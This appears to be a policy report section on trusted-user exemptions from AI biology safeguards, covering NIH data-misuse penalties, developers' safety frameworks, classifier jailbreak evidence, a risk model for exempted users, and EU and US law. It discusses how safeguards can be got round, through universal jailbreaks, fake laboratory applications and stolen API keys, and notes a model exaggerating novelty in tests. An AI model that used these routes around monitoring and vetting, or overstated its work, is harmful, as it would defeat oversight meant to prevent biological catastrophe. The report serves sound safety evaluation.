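The lengths of the suspensions are a little strange. Researchers who published too early lost access for six months, while most of those who did unapproved research lost it for three, even though NIH says early publication did not affect the protection of study participants. One scientist who noticed and reported the mistake got the same three months as others who did unapproved research, which gives scientists little reason to report their own mistakes.

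NIH seems to have been gentler over the next six years. *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, counted 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024, ten of which were only failures to cite the database in a publication. NIH imposed penalties in eight cases and was still investigating nine. It often did not penalize researchers who reported a problem themselves and fixed it quickly.

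NIH learns of violations from researchers' progress reports, their own admissions and whistleblowers, and GAO found that the agency did not proactively audit whether researchers followed the security rules. The violation rate of 0.1% could therefore mean that most scientists are careful or that NIH misses most violations, so it does not show that the threat of suspension works. If NIH caught one violation in ten and suspended access for three months each time, the average penalty for a violation would be about nine days without the data, which would not deter anyone who badly wanted to break the rules.

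*Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026) describes the most serious case. In 2018, a management professor at Cleveland State University applied for data from a study of children in Philadelphia, saying he would compare brain size and cognitive ability in men and women. In an email, a collaborator called this "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race and intelligence. The professor denies misleading NIH.

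In September 2019, a month after he and his collaborators published a paper on ancestry and intelligence, NIH ordered him to stop using the data and opened an investigation. About a year later, while the investigation was still open, NIH approved his request for data from a second study of children. In 2021 it suspended him for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever imposed. His university fired him the following year.

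Developers could easily repeat NIH's mistake with the second dataset. OpenAI runs several biology programmes with separate applications, so a group under investigation in one could receive approval in another if the reviewers don't share information. A suspension should automatically pause the group's other applications to the same company.

AMIA (2022), the American association for specialists in medical data, urged NIH to adopt strong audits and "stringent civil and criminal penalties". Heavier penalties would help only if NIH caught more violators. The same applies to AI developers, who may deter more misuse by detecting drift from approved uses within a week than by threatening a lifetime ban that they almost never impose.

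### What revocation cannot undo

NIH routinely tells offenders to destroy the data they downloaded. The Cleveland State professor said he had, but he could not say for certain whether a collaborator had copied the data from his home computer. McIntire reports that members of the group kept publishing work that drew on the second study.

An AI developer can recover even less. It can require a laboratory to delete the model's answers, but the scientists will remember the useful ones and may already have turned them into code, notes or frozen samples. In one of the weapons cases in Anthropic's September report, a group developing missiles in Yemen had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude by the time the company banned it. With a biology group, the developer would need the university's biosafety office to find and secure any dangerous samples, which is another reason to contact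 the institution quickly.

Restoring access doesn't undo the harm of a wrongful suspension either. The doctoral student might get her account back but miss her thesis deadline, and her colleagues may remember that she was once under suspicion. The developer could easily write a letter clearing her, and should do so without her having to ask.

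## How developers' safety frameworks judge exemptions

A developer's power to cut off approved users is part of its argument that it can approve them safely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards a model needs if it has dangerous capabilities. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer has to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and put deployment safeguards in place to limit misuse while the model is in service.

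An exemption removes a deployment safeguard for some users. If Anthropic would not release a model to the public without a biology classifier, it needs a reason to think that the virology group can safely use the same model without one. It could show that vetting and monitoring restrain the group as well as the classifier would or, independently, that a few users without the classifier add very little to the total risk.

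### The trusted-user criterion

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The policy applied a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to meet seven criteria to show that these protections were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model.

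On paper, one criterion in Anthropic's policy in 2025 required the company to decide when it might give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, and to demonstrate that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". Anthropic suggested that a combination of vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response might be enough.

Anthropic had been planning for such users since October 2024, when it revised the policy to treat them differently from the public. A model for general use had to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards, while a version for sufficiently trusted users needed access controls and monitoring instead. In a plan from the same month, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company called vetting a "compensating control", a security term for a measure that makes up for a missing one. It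 intended to judge partners on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their work was.

### How Anthropic justified the first exemptions

Anthropic's report on activating ASL-3 for Opus 4 sets out who could be exempted from certain classifier actions. An organisation needed an established relationship with Anthropic, which then checked that it was legitimate, had basic security measures and had followed the usage policy in the past. Anthropic kept monitoring exempted organisations and reserved the right to switch the classifiers back on if it found possible misuse or use outside the exemption's scope.

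Anthropic concluded that this met the goal of setting criteria for trusted users. The policy also required equivalence, which depends on evidence that the substitute controls work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) provides far more of that evidence for the classifiers than for the vetting.

| Claim | Published evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The classifiers block dangerous questions | They blocked every prompt or answer from an internal trial on planning a biological attack, and 99.7% in a test that disguised 25 harmful questions in many ways |
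| Breaking them takes skill and time | Of 339 people who got past an earlier version on one chemical weapons question, four managed all eight, after about 50 hours each on average |
| Anthropic can repair them | Retraining on known attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53% |
| Exempted users are unlikely to cause harm | Anthropic's judgement, based on its vetting, monitoring and security requirements |

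The public report has only two sentences on access controls. Later, Anthropic considers an attacker who gets approved under false pretences or steals an approved customer's API key, and calls this "overall unlikely". The company redacted the report, so it may have had better evidence internally.

Anthropic also had a reasonable argument for focusing most of its effort on risks other than exemptions. It interpreted its standard as requiring it to find the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It thought the most likely route was a public "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past the safeguards on most questions and that anyone can copy. An exemption helps only the people who hold it. Exemptions may also protect the classifiers a little, because a scientist who can apply for one has less reason to look for a jailbreak.

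But a misuser with an exemption gets better answers than most jailbreakers do. In the chemical weapons test, graders counted the useful details in each answer. Successful jailbreaks scored about 4.8 on average over the eight questions, while a model without safeguards scored about 7.0. Some of that gap arose because testers moved on as soon as an answer passed, whereas an approved user need not settle for a barely adequate answer.

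### What later versions kept and dropped

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone.

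Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, no longer includes the trusted-user criterion as a separate test. It still lists access controls for exempted users among the protections that the company promises to maintain or improve, but it omits the earlier wording about equivalent assurance.

| Point | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
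| Exemptions for trusted users | Allowed | Allowed |
| Standard for the substitute controls | Assurance equivalent to the normal safeguards | As robust as Anthropic's earlier protections, or more so |
| If the case for safety falls short | Anthropic restricts deployment | Anthropic explains in a Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risk |
| Regular reassessment | At least yearly | Risk Reports every three to six months |

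Under the standard it used in 2025, Anthropic had to compare the controls on exempted users with the classifier those controls replaced. It now compares its current protections with its earlier ones, so if it exempted a hundred times as many laboratories and vetted each one as carefully as before, it could argue that its protections were just as robust.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry set a stricter test, under which each developer should make a strong argument that its products will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This test also covers exempted users, since Mythos is one of those products. The number of exemptions matters too, because each one adds to the total risk. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee it.

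The recommendation also lets developers choose whether to restrict what the model will do, detect and act on misuse quickly, or do both. A developer could therefore lift a block and rely on monitoring, if the monitoring is good enough.

### CB-1, CB-2 and the approved laboratory

Anthropic judges biological and chemical danger against two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

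CB-2 concerns new weapons capable of doing at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the world-class specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit from. In the policy, Anthropic describes such a team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.

Anthropic treats its recent Mythos models as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. The distinction is very important for exemptions because vetting would probably exclude a CB-1 attacker more easily. That attacker has a degree and a laptop, and would struggle to find a university willing to apply for access. A CB-2 attacker has money, equipment and trained staff, and might look more impressive on an application form than a legitimate virology group.

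Anthropic's case for exempting biologists therefore seems to be that vetting keeps out novices and that expert teams do not yet gain enough from the model to develop a new kind of weapon. The second claim depends on the model's weaknesses. If a future Mythos model crosses CB-2, Anthropic will have to rely on vetting and monitoring to stop expert teams, the attackers best at passing as legitimate scientists.

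An expert could still do harm with a model below CB-2, as Anthropic's own warning about Fable 5 suggests.

#### How close Mythos 5.2 came

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes some of the biological results from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. Anthropic gave teams up to 16 hours with Mythos 5.2 to work on a task involving either bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, or rare earths. Each task had 16 participants, and 13 on the bacteriophage task and 14 on the rare earths task said they could not have finished in that time without the model.

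Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with an earlier estimate of 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. However, no team's plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model exaggerated the novelty of small changes to existing work and cited papers only superficially relevant to the task. The company concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

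thezvi agrees with that conclusion but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed it. This is a practical problem for approved laboratories as well. The number of days saved nearly doubled from one model to the other, and a university cannot tell how much further the results can rise before Anthropic has to reconsider its exemption.

These tests measure what the model can do for anyone who has access to it. The system cards describe the people with access much more briefly. Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5 refers to "a small number of trusted partners", and its September card for Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) refers to vetted individuals and organisations. Neither card gives a figure, although the argument for exemptions depends heavily on how many such users there are.

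### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind count vetting

OpenAI treats vetting itself as a safeguard. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has two levels of concern for biology. A model rated High could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and a model rated Critical could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI can release a model rated High only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

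OpenAI's framework lists three claims the company can make about malicious users. Robustness means they cannot get the model to help them. Usage monitoring means OpenAI will catch them before they do unacceptable harm. Trust-based access means the people who can use the model will not use it to cause severe harm.

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without real-time blocking and relies mainly on trust-based access. Anthropic's 2025 criterion required an equivalent safeguard wherever its classifier was removed. GPT-Rosalind never had one, so OpenAI can start by vetting users and does not need to show that vetting is as good as a classifier.

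This approach organises a safety argument clearly, but trust is harder to test than robustness. Testers can send a classifier thousands of harmful questions in an afternoon, but they have no comparably quick way to check whether a university will supervise its staff for the next two years. OpenAI's levels leave the same gap as Anthropic's thresholds, because OpenAI defines High by help to novices, while most people with access to GPT-Rosalind are trained biologists.

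Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, includes user verification, monitoring and jailbreak patching among the possible safeguards against misuse. The company assesses these safeguards in a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, which considers how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. It could include approved biologists in the overall assessment of misuse risk or write a separate safety case for them. It may have to choose soon, because it has told the British government that it will look to provide trusted access to Gemini.

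xAI's 2025 risk framework allows the company to reserve a model's full functionality for trusted parties, partners and government agencies. That is closer to a description of vetted access than a standard for judging it.

### The equivalence argument

Put together, the reasoning behind these exemptions runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a few users have exemptions.
2. Vetting makes it unlikely that any of them intends harm.
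3. Monitoring reveals misuse before the misuser has learned enough to act.
4. The developer can then remove the misuser in time.
5. The exemptions therefore add little risk, and the total stays within the limit that the framework sets.

#### Few users

Anthropic has used similar reasoning about its own employees. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from its standard for protecting model weights. It explained that the weapons threats it was considering involved large numbers of people using unguarded models, and that the relatively few employees who might steal the weights added little to the risk. That reasoning fits well with exempting a few dozen laboratories, but not several thousand.

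The number of users with access to restricted models is likely to rise. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic had recently expanded its verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. It also reported that Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cyber programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses. A code scanner is of little use to a bioweapons developer, but commercial products can extend access to a restricted model well beyond the first approved users.

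#### Users who rarely intend harm

Most scientists are honest, but applicants for an exemption are not a random sample of scientists, because somebody who wants to make a weapon has an unusually strong reason to apply. Vetting has to offset this bias before it can make approved users safer than everyone else.

Developers could test their vetting by attacking it, as they do with classifiers. In 2007, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented a company and applied for a licence to buy radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted the licence within 28 days. OpenAI or Anthropic could hire a team to invent laboratories, borrow real credentials (with permission) and apply for access. If 20 false applications produced six approvals, the developer would know that its vetting was weak and have a figure to improve on. An approval rate of zero would be much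 better evidence than a statement that abuse is unlikely.

#### Misuse that monitoring can catch in time

In 2025, Anthropic assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would give monitoring time to work. The assumption is sensible for novices, who need help at every stage, but a trained virologist may need help with only one or two steps and could get it in an afternoon. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards gave less protection against attackers who needed relatively little guidance.

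Short retention periods and slow reviews make it harder still to catch such a person in time.

#### Users whom the developer can remove

Developers should count removing a user's access as a success only if it happened before the user learned anything dangerous, because removal cannot take back answers the user already has. This standard is much harder to meet than eventually closing the account.

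Anthropic's 2025 plan for checking whether its access controls still worked concentrated on reports of leaked credentials, especially from exempted organisations. This is a good way to detect stolen credentials that are being sold, but it would not reveal a thief who keeps them or an approved scientist who misuses their own account.

#### Stolen credentials

Someone who steals an exempted key gets a vetted user's access without being vetted. Developers spend heavily on protecting model weights, but a key stolen from an approved virology group would give the thief the same answers, and it might be protected only by the security of a postdoc's laptop. Each additional approved laboratory gives thieves another target, and they will choose the least secure one.

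A developer can disable a stolen key within minutes of noticing the theft, but it cannot recover stolen weights. Developers can also make a key less useful elsewhere by tying it to the university's network or to particular machines. That would help against remote thieves but not against a malicious colleague on site.

#### Whether the total is small enough

The conclusion depends on what "equivalent" means. Suppose 100 million people use a public model and one in a million of them wants to make a biological weapon. If the classifiers stop 99% of those 100 people, one gets through.

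Now suppose 10,000 users have exemptions, and vetting has missed one who is dangerous. That rate, one in 10,000, is higher because dangerous people have a reason to apply. If monitoring has a 50% chance of stopping that person in time, the expected number of dangerous users who get through is 0.5.

The exemptions are safer than the public service if a developer counts the dangerous people each lets through, because the exemptions let through half as many. They are far more dangerous if it measures the risk per user, because the average exempted user is 5,000 times as likely to be dangerous. Exemptions also raise the total number of dangerous people let through by half, from 1 to 1.5. A developer could justify almost any programme if it chose its measure after seeing the figures.

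Total risk is the better measure for public safety, since an epidemic does the same harm whichever service the attacker used. Risk per user is still useful because it shows how total risk would change if the programme grew.

### From 100 exempted users to 100,000

Let *N* be the number of exempted users. In a given year, each has a probability *m* of misusing their access to seek a weapon and a probability *k* of losing control of the account to an outsider who does. The developer stops a fraction *d* of these people in time. Each of the rest has a probability *h* of causing a catastrophe that they could not have caused without the exemption. The expected number of catastrophes a year is:

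*R = N(m + k)(1 − d)h*

Suppose *m* is 1 in 10,000, *k* is 1 in 100,000, *d* is 50% and *h* is 1 in 1,000. All four figures are invented. When *R* is small, it nearly equals the chance of a catastrophe that year.

| Exempted users | Misusers not stopped, per year | Yearly chance of catastrophe | The same, if controls weaken with growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0055 | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 180,000 |
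| 1,000 | 0.055 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 800 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 27 |

With the same controls, a thousand times as many users means a thousand times the risk. The last column uses more pessimistic assumptions because large programmes often vet people faster and review flags more slowly. Its assumptions are that at 10,000 users *m* rises to 1 in 5,000 and the developer stops 40% of misusers, and that at 100,000 users *m* is 1 in 2,000 and the developer stops only 25%.

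If a framework allowed a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from exemptions, the developer could approve about 1,800 users under the original assumptions. To approve 100,000 within the same limit, it would have to stop about 99.1% of misusers in time instead of 50%. It could also improve the vetting, or narrow each exemption to lower *h*. Narrowing exemptions may be the easiest of these changes, because most approved biologists probably do not need help with every dangerous topic.

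A growing programme also brings more benefits. If each laboratory contributed as much to medicine as the last, the ratio of benefit to risk would stay the same, and a developer that was right to approve the first hundred users would be right to approve the next hundred thousand. This argument has some force under Anthropic's current policy, in which the company weighs risks against benefits. It is weaker if the developer approves the most valuable projects first, and it fails if there is a level of risk that no benefit to the developer's customers should excuse.

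No one can fill in the table with real figures. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it could not set a precise target for its safeguards because no solid statistics exist on how likely AI is to help people build such weapons. That is a fair reason not to set a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe, but a developer can still limit the number of exempt users, which it can count exactly.

Anthropic's 2025 plan required a new assessment before the company released a substantially different model or offered a significantly new form of access. The number of exempted people could easily grow steadily without triggering one. To address this, a developer could publish a cap of, say, 2,000 exempted people and raise it only after reassessing its vetting and monitoring.

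### What outsiders have checked

An independent review in September 2026 examined the public evidence behind Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. The reviewers agreed that the model probably had not, but were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that judgement.

Much of the evidence came from experts who used the model and then assessed how much it helped. The reviewers thought there might have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three commented on chemical weapons. A small panel can be right, but its members may all overlook the same thing, and one changed opinion could alter the result.

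The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, underestimated the model. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours for running tools, a graphics processor and an allowance of one million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers priced those tokens at $50, less than a well-funded misuser would spend, and estimated that the humans had two to ten times as many resources. They wanted Anthropic to raise the model's budget or show that extra computing made no difference.

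Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a similar version of the model to test for other dangers. If Anthropic is wrong about CB-2, the error matters most for exempted users, because a well-resourced team would still face a classifier on Fable but might not if it were approved to use Mythos.

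Three outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, tested the next model, the one behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, before its release, according to Help Net Security. Such tests can show what the model would do for the virology group, but not whether Anthropic's reviewers would notice that the group had added a second virus, because that depends on Anthropic's staff and records.

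The company's own rules rarely require it to open those records. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. A large increase in biology exemptions would not require a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review since April 2026 and could request one on exemptions. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the safeguards work.

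Third-party evaluators working inside the companies could do more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Whether the evaluators examine biology exemptions will depend on their remit and on what the companies let them see.

To examine exemptions properly, evaluators would need the number of exempted organisations and people, a sample of approved and rejected applications, and the time from each serious flag to a decision. They would also need to submit false applications without warning the staff who review them. They would not need to see a laboratory's unpublished research, except in the few flagged queries that an evaluator with the right expertise rechecks. They could then publish the totals and error rates without naming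 any university.

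## How laws and regulators treat vetted access

Evaluators invited into a company see only what it lets them see. A regulator with legal powers could demand more, such as the number of exempted laboratories or the reasons for approving one. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but none of these laws sets terms for use agreements or suspensions. Whether a regulator learns of the virology group's exemption depends on companies' general duties to assess risks, publish reports and disclose accidents.

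### How the European Code counts an exemption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models on the European market. These developers must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice that gives them a detailed way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's Safety and Security chapter as a minimum standard that may influence expectations outside Europe.

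The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's web copy, treats vetted access as a safeguard. Its example mitigations include "limiting API access to vetted users". In the example, a developer starts with a few customers and admits more as monitoring gives it confidence. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its first partners in roughly this way. An exemption from Fable's classifier is different, because the public already has the model and the approved laboratory gets it without that safeguard.

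In the Code, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including versions with few or no safeguards. Anthropic therefore can't limit its assessment to Fable, the version with the classifier. It has to describe both Fable and Mythos, and how their safeguards and risks differ, in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

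Under the Code, vetting counts as a safeguard, the absence of a classifier counts as a weakening, and the developer has to justify their combined effect. This is similar to the equivalence argument in developers' own frameworks, except that a regulator can read the developer's justification.

#### Whether vetting has to survive an attack

Signatories to the Code must make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code gives two examples of such pressure: jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals. Both target the model, but an attacker could also target the vetting process, by applying on behalf of a fake laboratory or stealing a postdoc's access key.

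Vetted access is on the list of safeguards, so the robustness requirement should apply to it too. But the Code doesn't describe how to test vetting, and it lets developers take their "release and distribution strategy" into account. A developer could argue that 50 carefully chosen laboratories put much less pressure on its safeguards than 100 million members of the public. That argument is reasonable for casual misuse, but weak for a well-funded team that has targeted the exemption because it is the easiest way to get access.

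The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". An exemption deliberately deactivates safeguards, so a developer ought to work out what would happen if an approved user turned out to be dangerous.

#### What happens as the programme grows

Anthropic's policy would let the number of exempted people rise steadily without a new assessment. The Code makes this harder. It lists the numbers of business users and end users among possible sources of risk, and it requires a developer to update its Model Report if changes in how people use the model materially undermine its case for safety. Growth from 100 approved biologists to 10,000 would probably be material. Even without such changes, a developer generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

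Signatories must also name the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. A developer could specify "more than 2,000 exempted people", which would give the AI Office a figure to check. But the Code does not obviously forbid a vague condition, such as significant changes in deployment.

#### Who can check the developer's claims

The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. That exception could matter for Anthropic's life-science programme, which the company developed with the US government. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

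Signatories also have to give independent evaluators free access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. For biology, this should mean a model without the classifier, which would address some of the complaints about the lack of outside tests of Mythos 5.1. This access would not reveal how often Anthropic approves false applications.

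The Commission could investigate that itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is still unclear how the Commission will use these powers on biology exemptions. It also needs staff with the time and expertise to read the answers it receives, and in 2025 the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

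OpenAI might argue that GPT-Rosalind falls outside the AI Act, which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Mythos could not qualify for this exemption because it is the same model as Fable, which anyone can use for other purposes, such as writing marketing copy. GPT-Rosalind is a harder case because it is a specialist model that OpenAI also offers to drug companies, and lawyers could argue either way.

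Regulators have some reason to allow exemptions, because the Code's opening principles encourage targeted methods that reduce biosecurity risk without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities. An exemption for a vaccine laboratory would be one example.

### What California makes developers disclose

*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is California's main law on frontier models. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have heavier duties.

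A developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so giving Mythos to a single approved laboratory would count, but giving it to someone mainly to evaluate it would not. The report has to include the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on use. An exemption is almost by definition not generally applicable, so a developer could probably comply without mentioning one.

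A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of the other steps it took under its safety framework. These summaries might mention exemptions, but the law doesn't require the developer to report how many users are exempt or how it vets them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models discloses that exemptions exist, but not how many laboratories have one.

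#### Which promises the state can enforce

California's most useful tool may be its requirement that large AI developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a framework includes a rule for vetting exempted users, the attorney general can enforce that rule.

It therefore matters which document contains the rule. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the company complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The promise to maintain or improve access controls for exempted users is in the voluntary policy, so failing to maintain those controls would break California law only if Anthropic had made a matching promise in the compliance framework.

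A second rule partly closes the gap by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, whether or not those statements appear in the compliance framework. Anthropic could weaken its vetting, but it could not knowingly keep telling the public that the vetting was as strict as before.

Such a statement is difficult to check from outside. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or public safety, though it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. An employee who sees applications being approved unread may be the most likely source of evidence. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk.

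#### When misuse becomes an incident

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Misuse by an approved biologist would rarely qualify as a critical safety incident. The relevant kind of incident is harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A biological risk is catastrophic in this sense only if the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon, and one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose the virology group's doctoral student used the model to plan such a weapon and OpenAI caught her before she ordered anything. No harm would have occurred, so OpenAI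 would apparently have nothing to report. The 24-hour rule would not require a report either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

The law is less clear about an accident that made three people ill. A lawyer might argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised on a small scale, or that none had. A cautious developer would report the accident. The law encourages some voluntary reporting, but only of incidents involving models below the frontier.

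The theft of an approved user's key isn't on the list. California does cover unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but a thief who uses the key to query the model doesn't gain access to its weights.

### New York, Illinois and private certification

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The shorter deadline will help in an emergency, but it probably won't apply to misuse that a developer catches before anyone gets hurt, because New York borrowed much of California's definition of an incident.

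Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor could be the first outsider with a legal mandate to check whether a developer's staff keep its promises about exemptions. But the audit covers only what the developer has promised, so if its framework contains one sentence about vetting approved users, the auditor may need only to confirm that some vetting took place.

California's SB 813 began as a proposal for state-approved private bodies to certify AI developers in return for some protection in lawsuits. Virginia is looking at a similar idea. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that the state's 2026 legislation directed a commission to study "independent verification organizations", to which developers would voluntarily submit their systems. SecureBio is a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, so it might do some of this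 work itself.

A certifier could examine vetting more closely than most regulators could afford to, but it would have to be willing to fail developers that pay its fees. Legal protection for certified companies would also weaken their incentive to vet carefully. If OpenAI could defeat a lawsuit over an outbreak by showing its certificate, it would have less reason to investigate a doubtful laboratory.

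### Washington's part in deciding who gets access

The US government has more influence over Anthropic's biology exemptions than any of these laws gives a regulator, but very little of that influence comes from published rules. In September, Anthropic was limiting Mythos 5.1 to US organisations, and its announcement said it was coordinating with the government to expand access to "domestic and international partners".

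Anthropic did not explain there what the government does. It might check applicants against intelligence records, approve each one, or only comment on Anthropic's criteria. A rejected laboratory can complain to Anthropic if the company made the decision, but if a federal official made it, the laboratory may not know whom to ask or whether it has a right to an answer.

Anthropic is a little clearer about cybersecurity. For its highest tier, which covers organisations that test systems such as power grids, it reviews each applicant "in collaboration with the US government", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The article mentions no such step for the lower tiers. A similar division would make sense in biology, with federal review for work on the most dangerous pathogens and none for groups that want help with protein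 design.

The government has also intervened less formally. Earlier in 2026, when about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, administration officials opposed Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 more, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The officials cited security, but one source also worried that new users would take up computing power the government wanted for itself. The objection did not last, and Anthropic later extended the cybersecurity programme to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. A laboratory waiting for access during such a dispute could not have known that its application depended partly on the supply of computing power.

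The June cut-off was more abrupt. SecureBio writes that the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and that it has kept the right to reimpose its restrictions. A European university therefore has to plan for the possibility that a US developer will approve it and the US government will later cut off its access.

#### Guidance without legal force

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for the government. In January 2025, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it published a draft guide to managing misuse risk. The voluntary guide includes limits on who can use a model as one possible safeguard, but it does not set a standard for use agreements, renewal or revocation.

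Britain's AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in the same year. Under these principles, a developer states what its safeguards have to achieve, collects evidence that they work, and plans how to reassess them after release. The same steps would suit an exemption for vetted users. For example, a developer could state in advance what share of false applications it would tolerate approving, and test its vetting against that figure. But the institute cannot require developers to do this.

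The British government is also about to become a major beneficiary of vetted access, because OpenAI and Anthropic have promised its AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access. This may give officials practical experience of what an approved institution needs, but it may also make them slightly reluctant to criticise the companies' terms.

### Rules that start at the laboratory door

Biology's own regulators mostly oversee physical materials and laboratory experiments, not the tools scientists use to plan them. The select agent programme, for example, controls who may hold the anthrax bacterium, but it does not cover a scientist who only asks a model about the bacterium.

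The US government's May 2024 policy on dual-use research covered federally supported experiments with certain pathogens and toxins. It encouraged institutions to consider the risks of purely computational work, including work with AI, but did not require the same review for it. A presidential order in May 2025 called for a replacement policy. In September 2026, the physician Gounder (2026) argued in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic had blocked the five biology cases voluntarily and that no legal safeguards protected against such use.

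Making a biological weapon is a serious crime in the United States and in Europe, so Gounder's claim is too sweeping if it means that the scientists could lawfully have done anything. But Gounder is right about the earlier stages, because a scientist can do much of the design of a risky experiment before any biosafety rule applies.

In August 2026, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed replacing its guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA with a broader policy on all biohazards. The proposal, *Request for Comment* (2026), would also strengthen the committees that review such work at each institution. Comments closed on 19 October. If NIH adopts the policy, a committee would be more likely to hear about the virology group's second virus when it arrived in a freezer, but the group might already have been asking a model questions for months.

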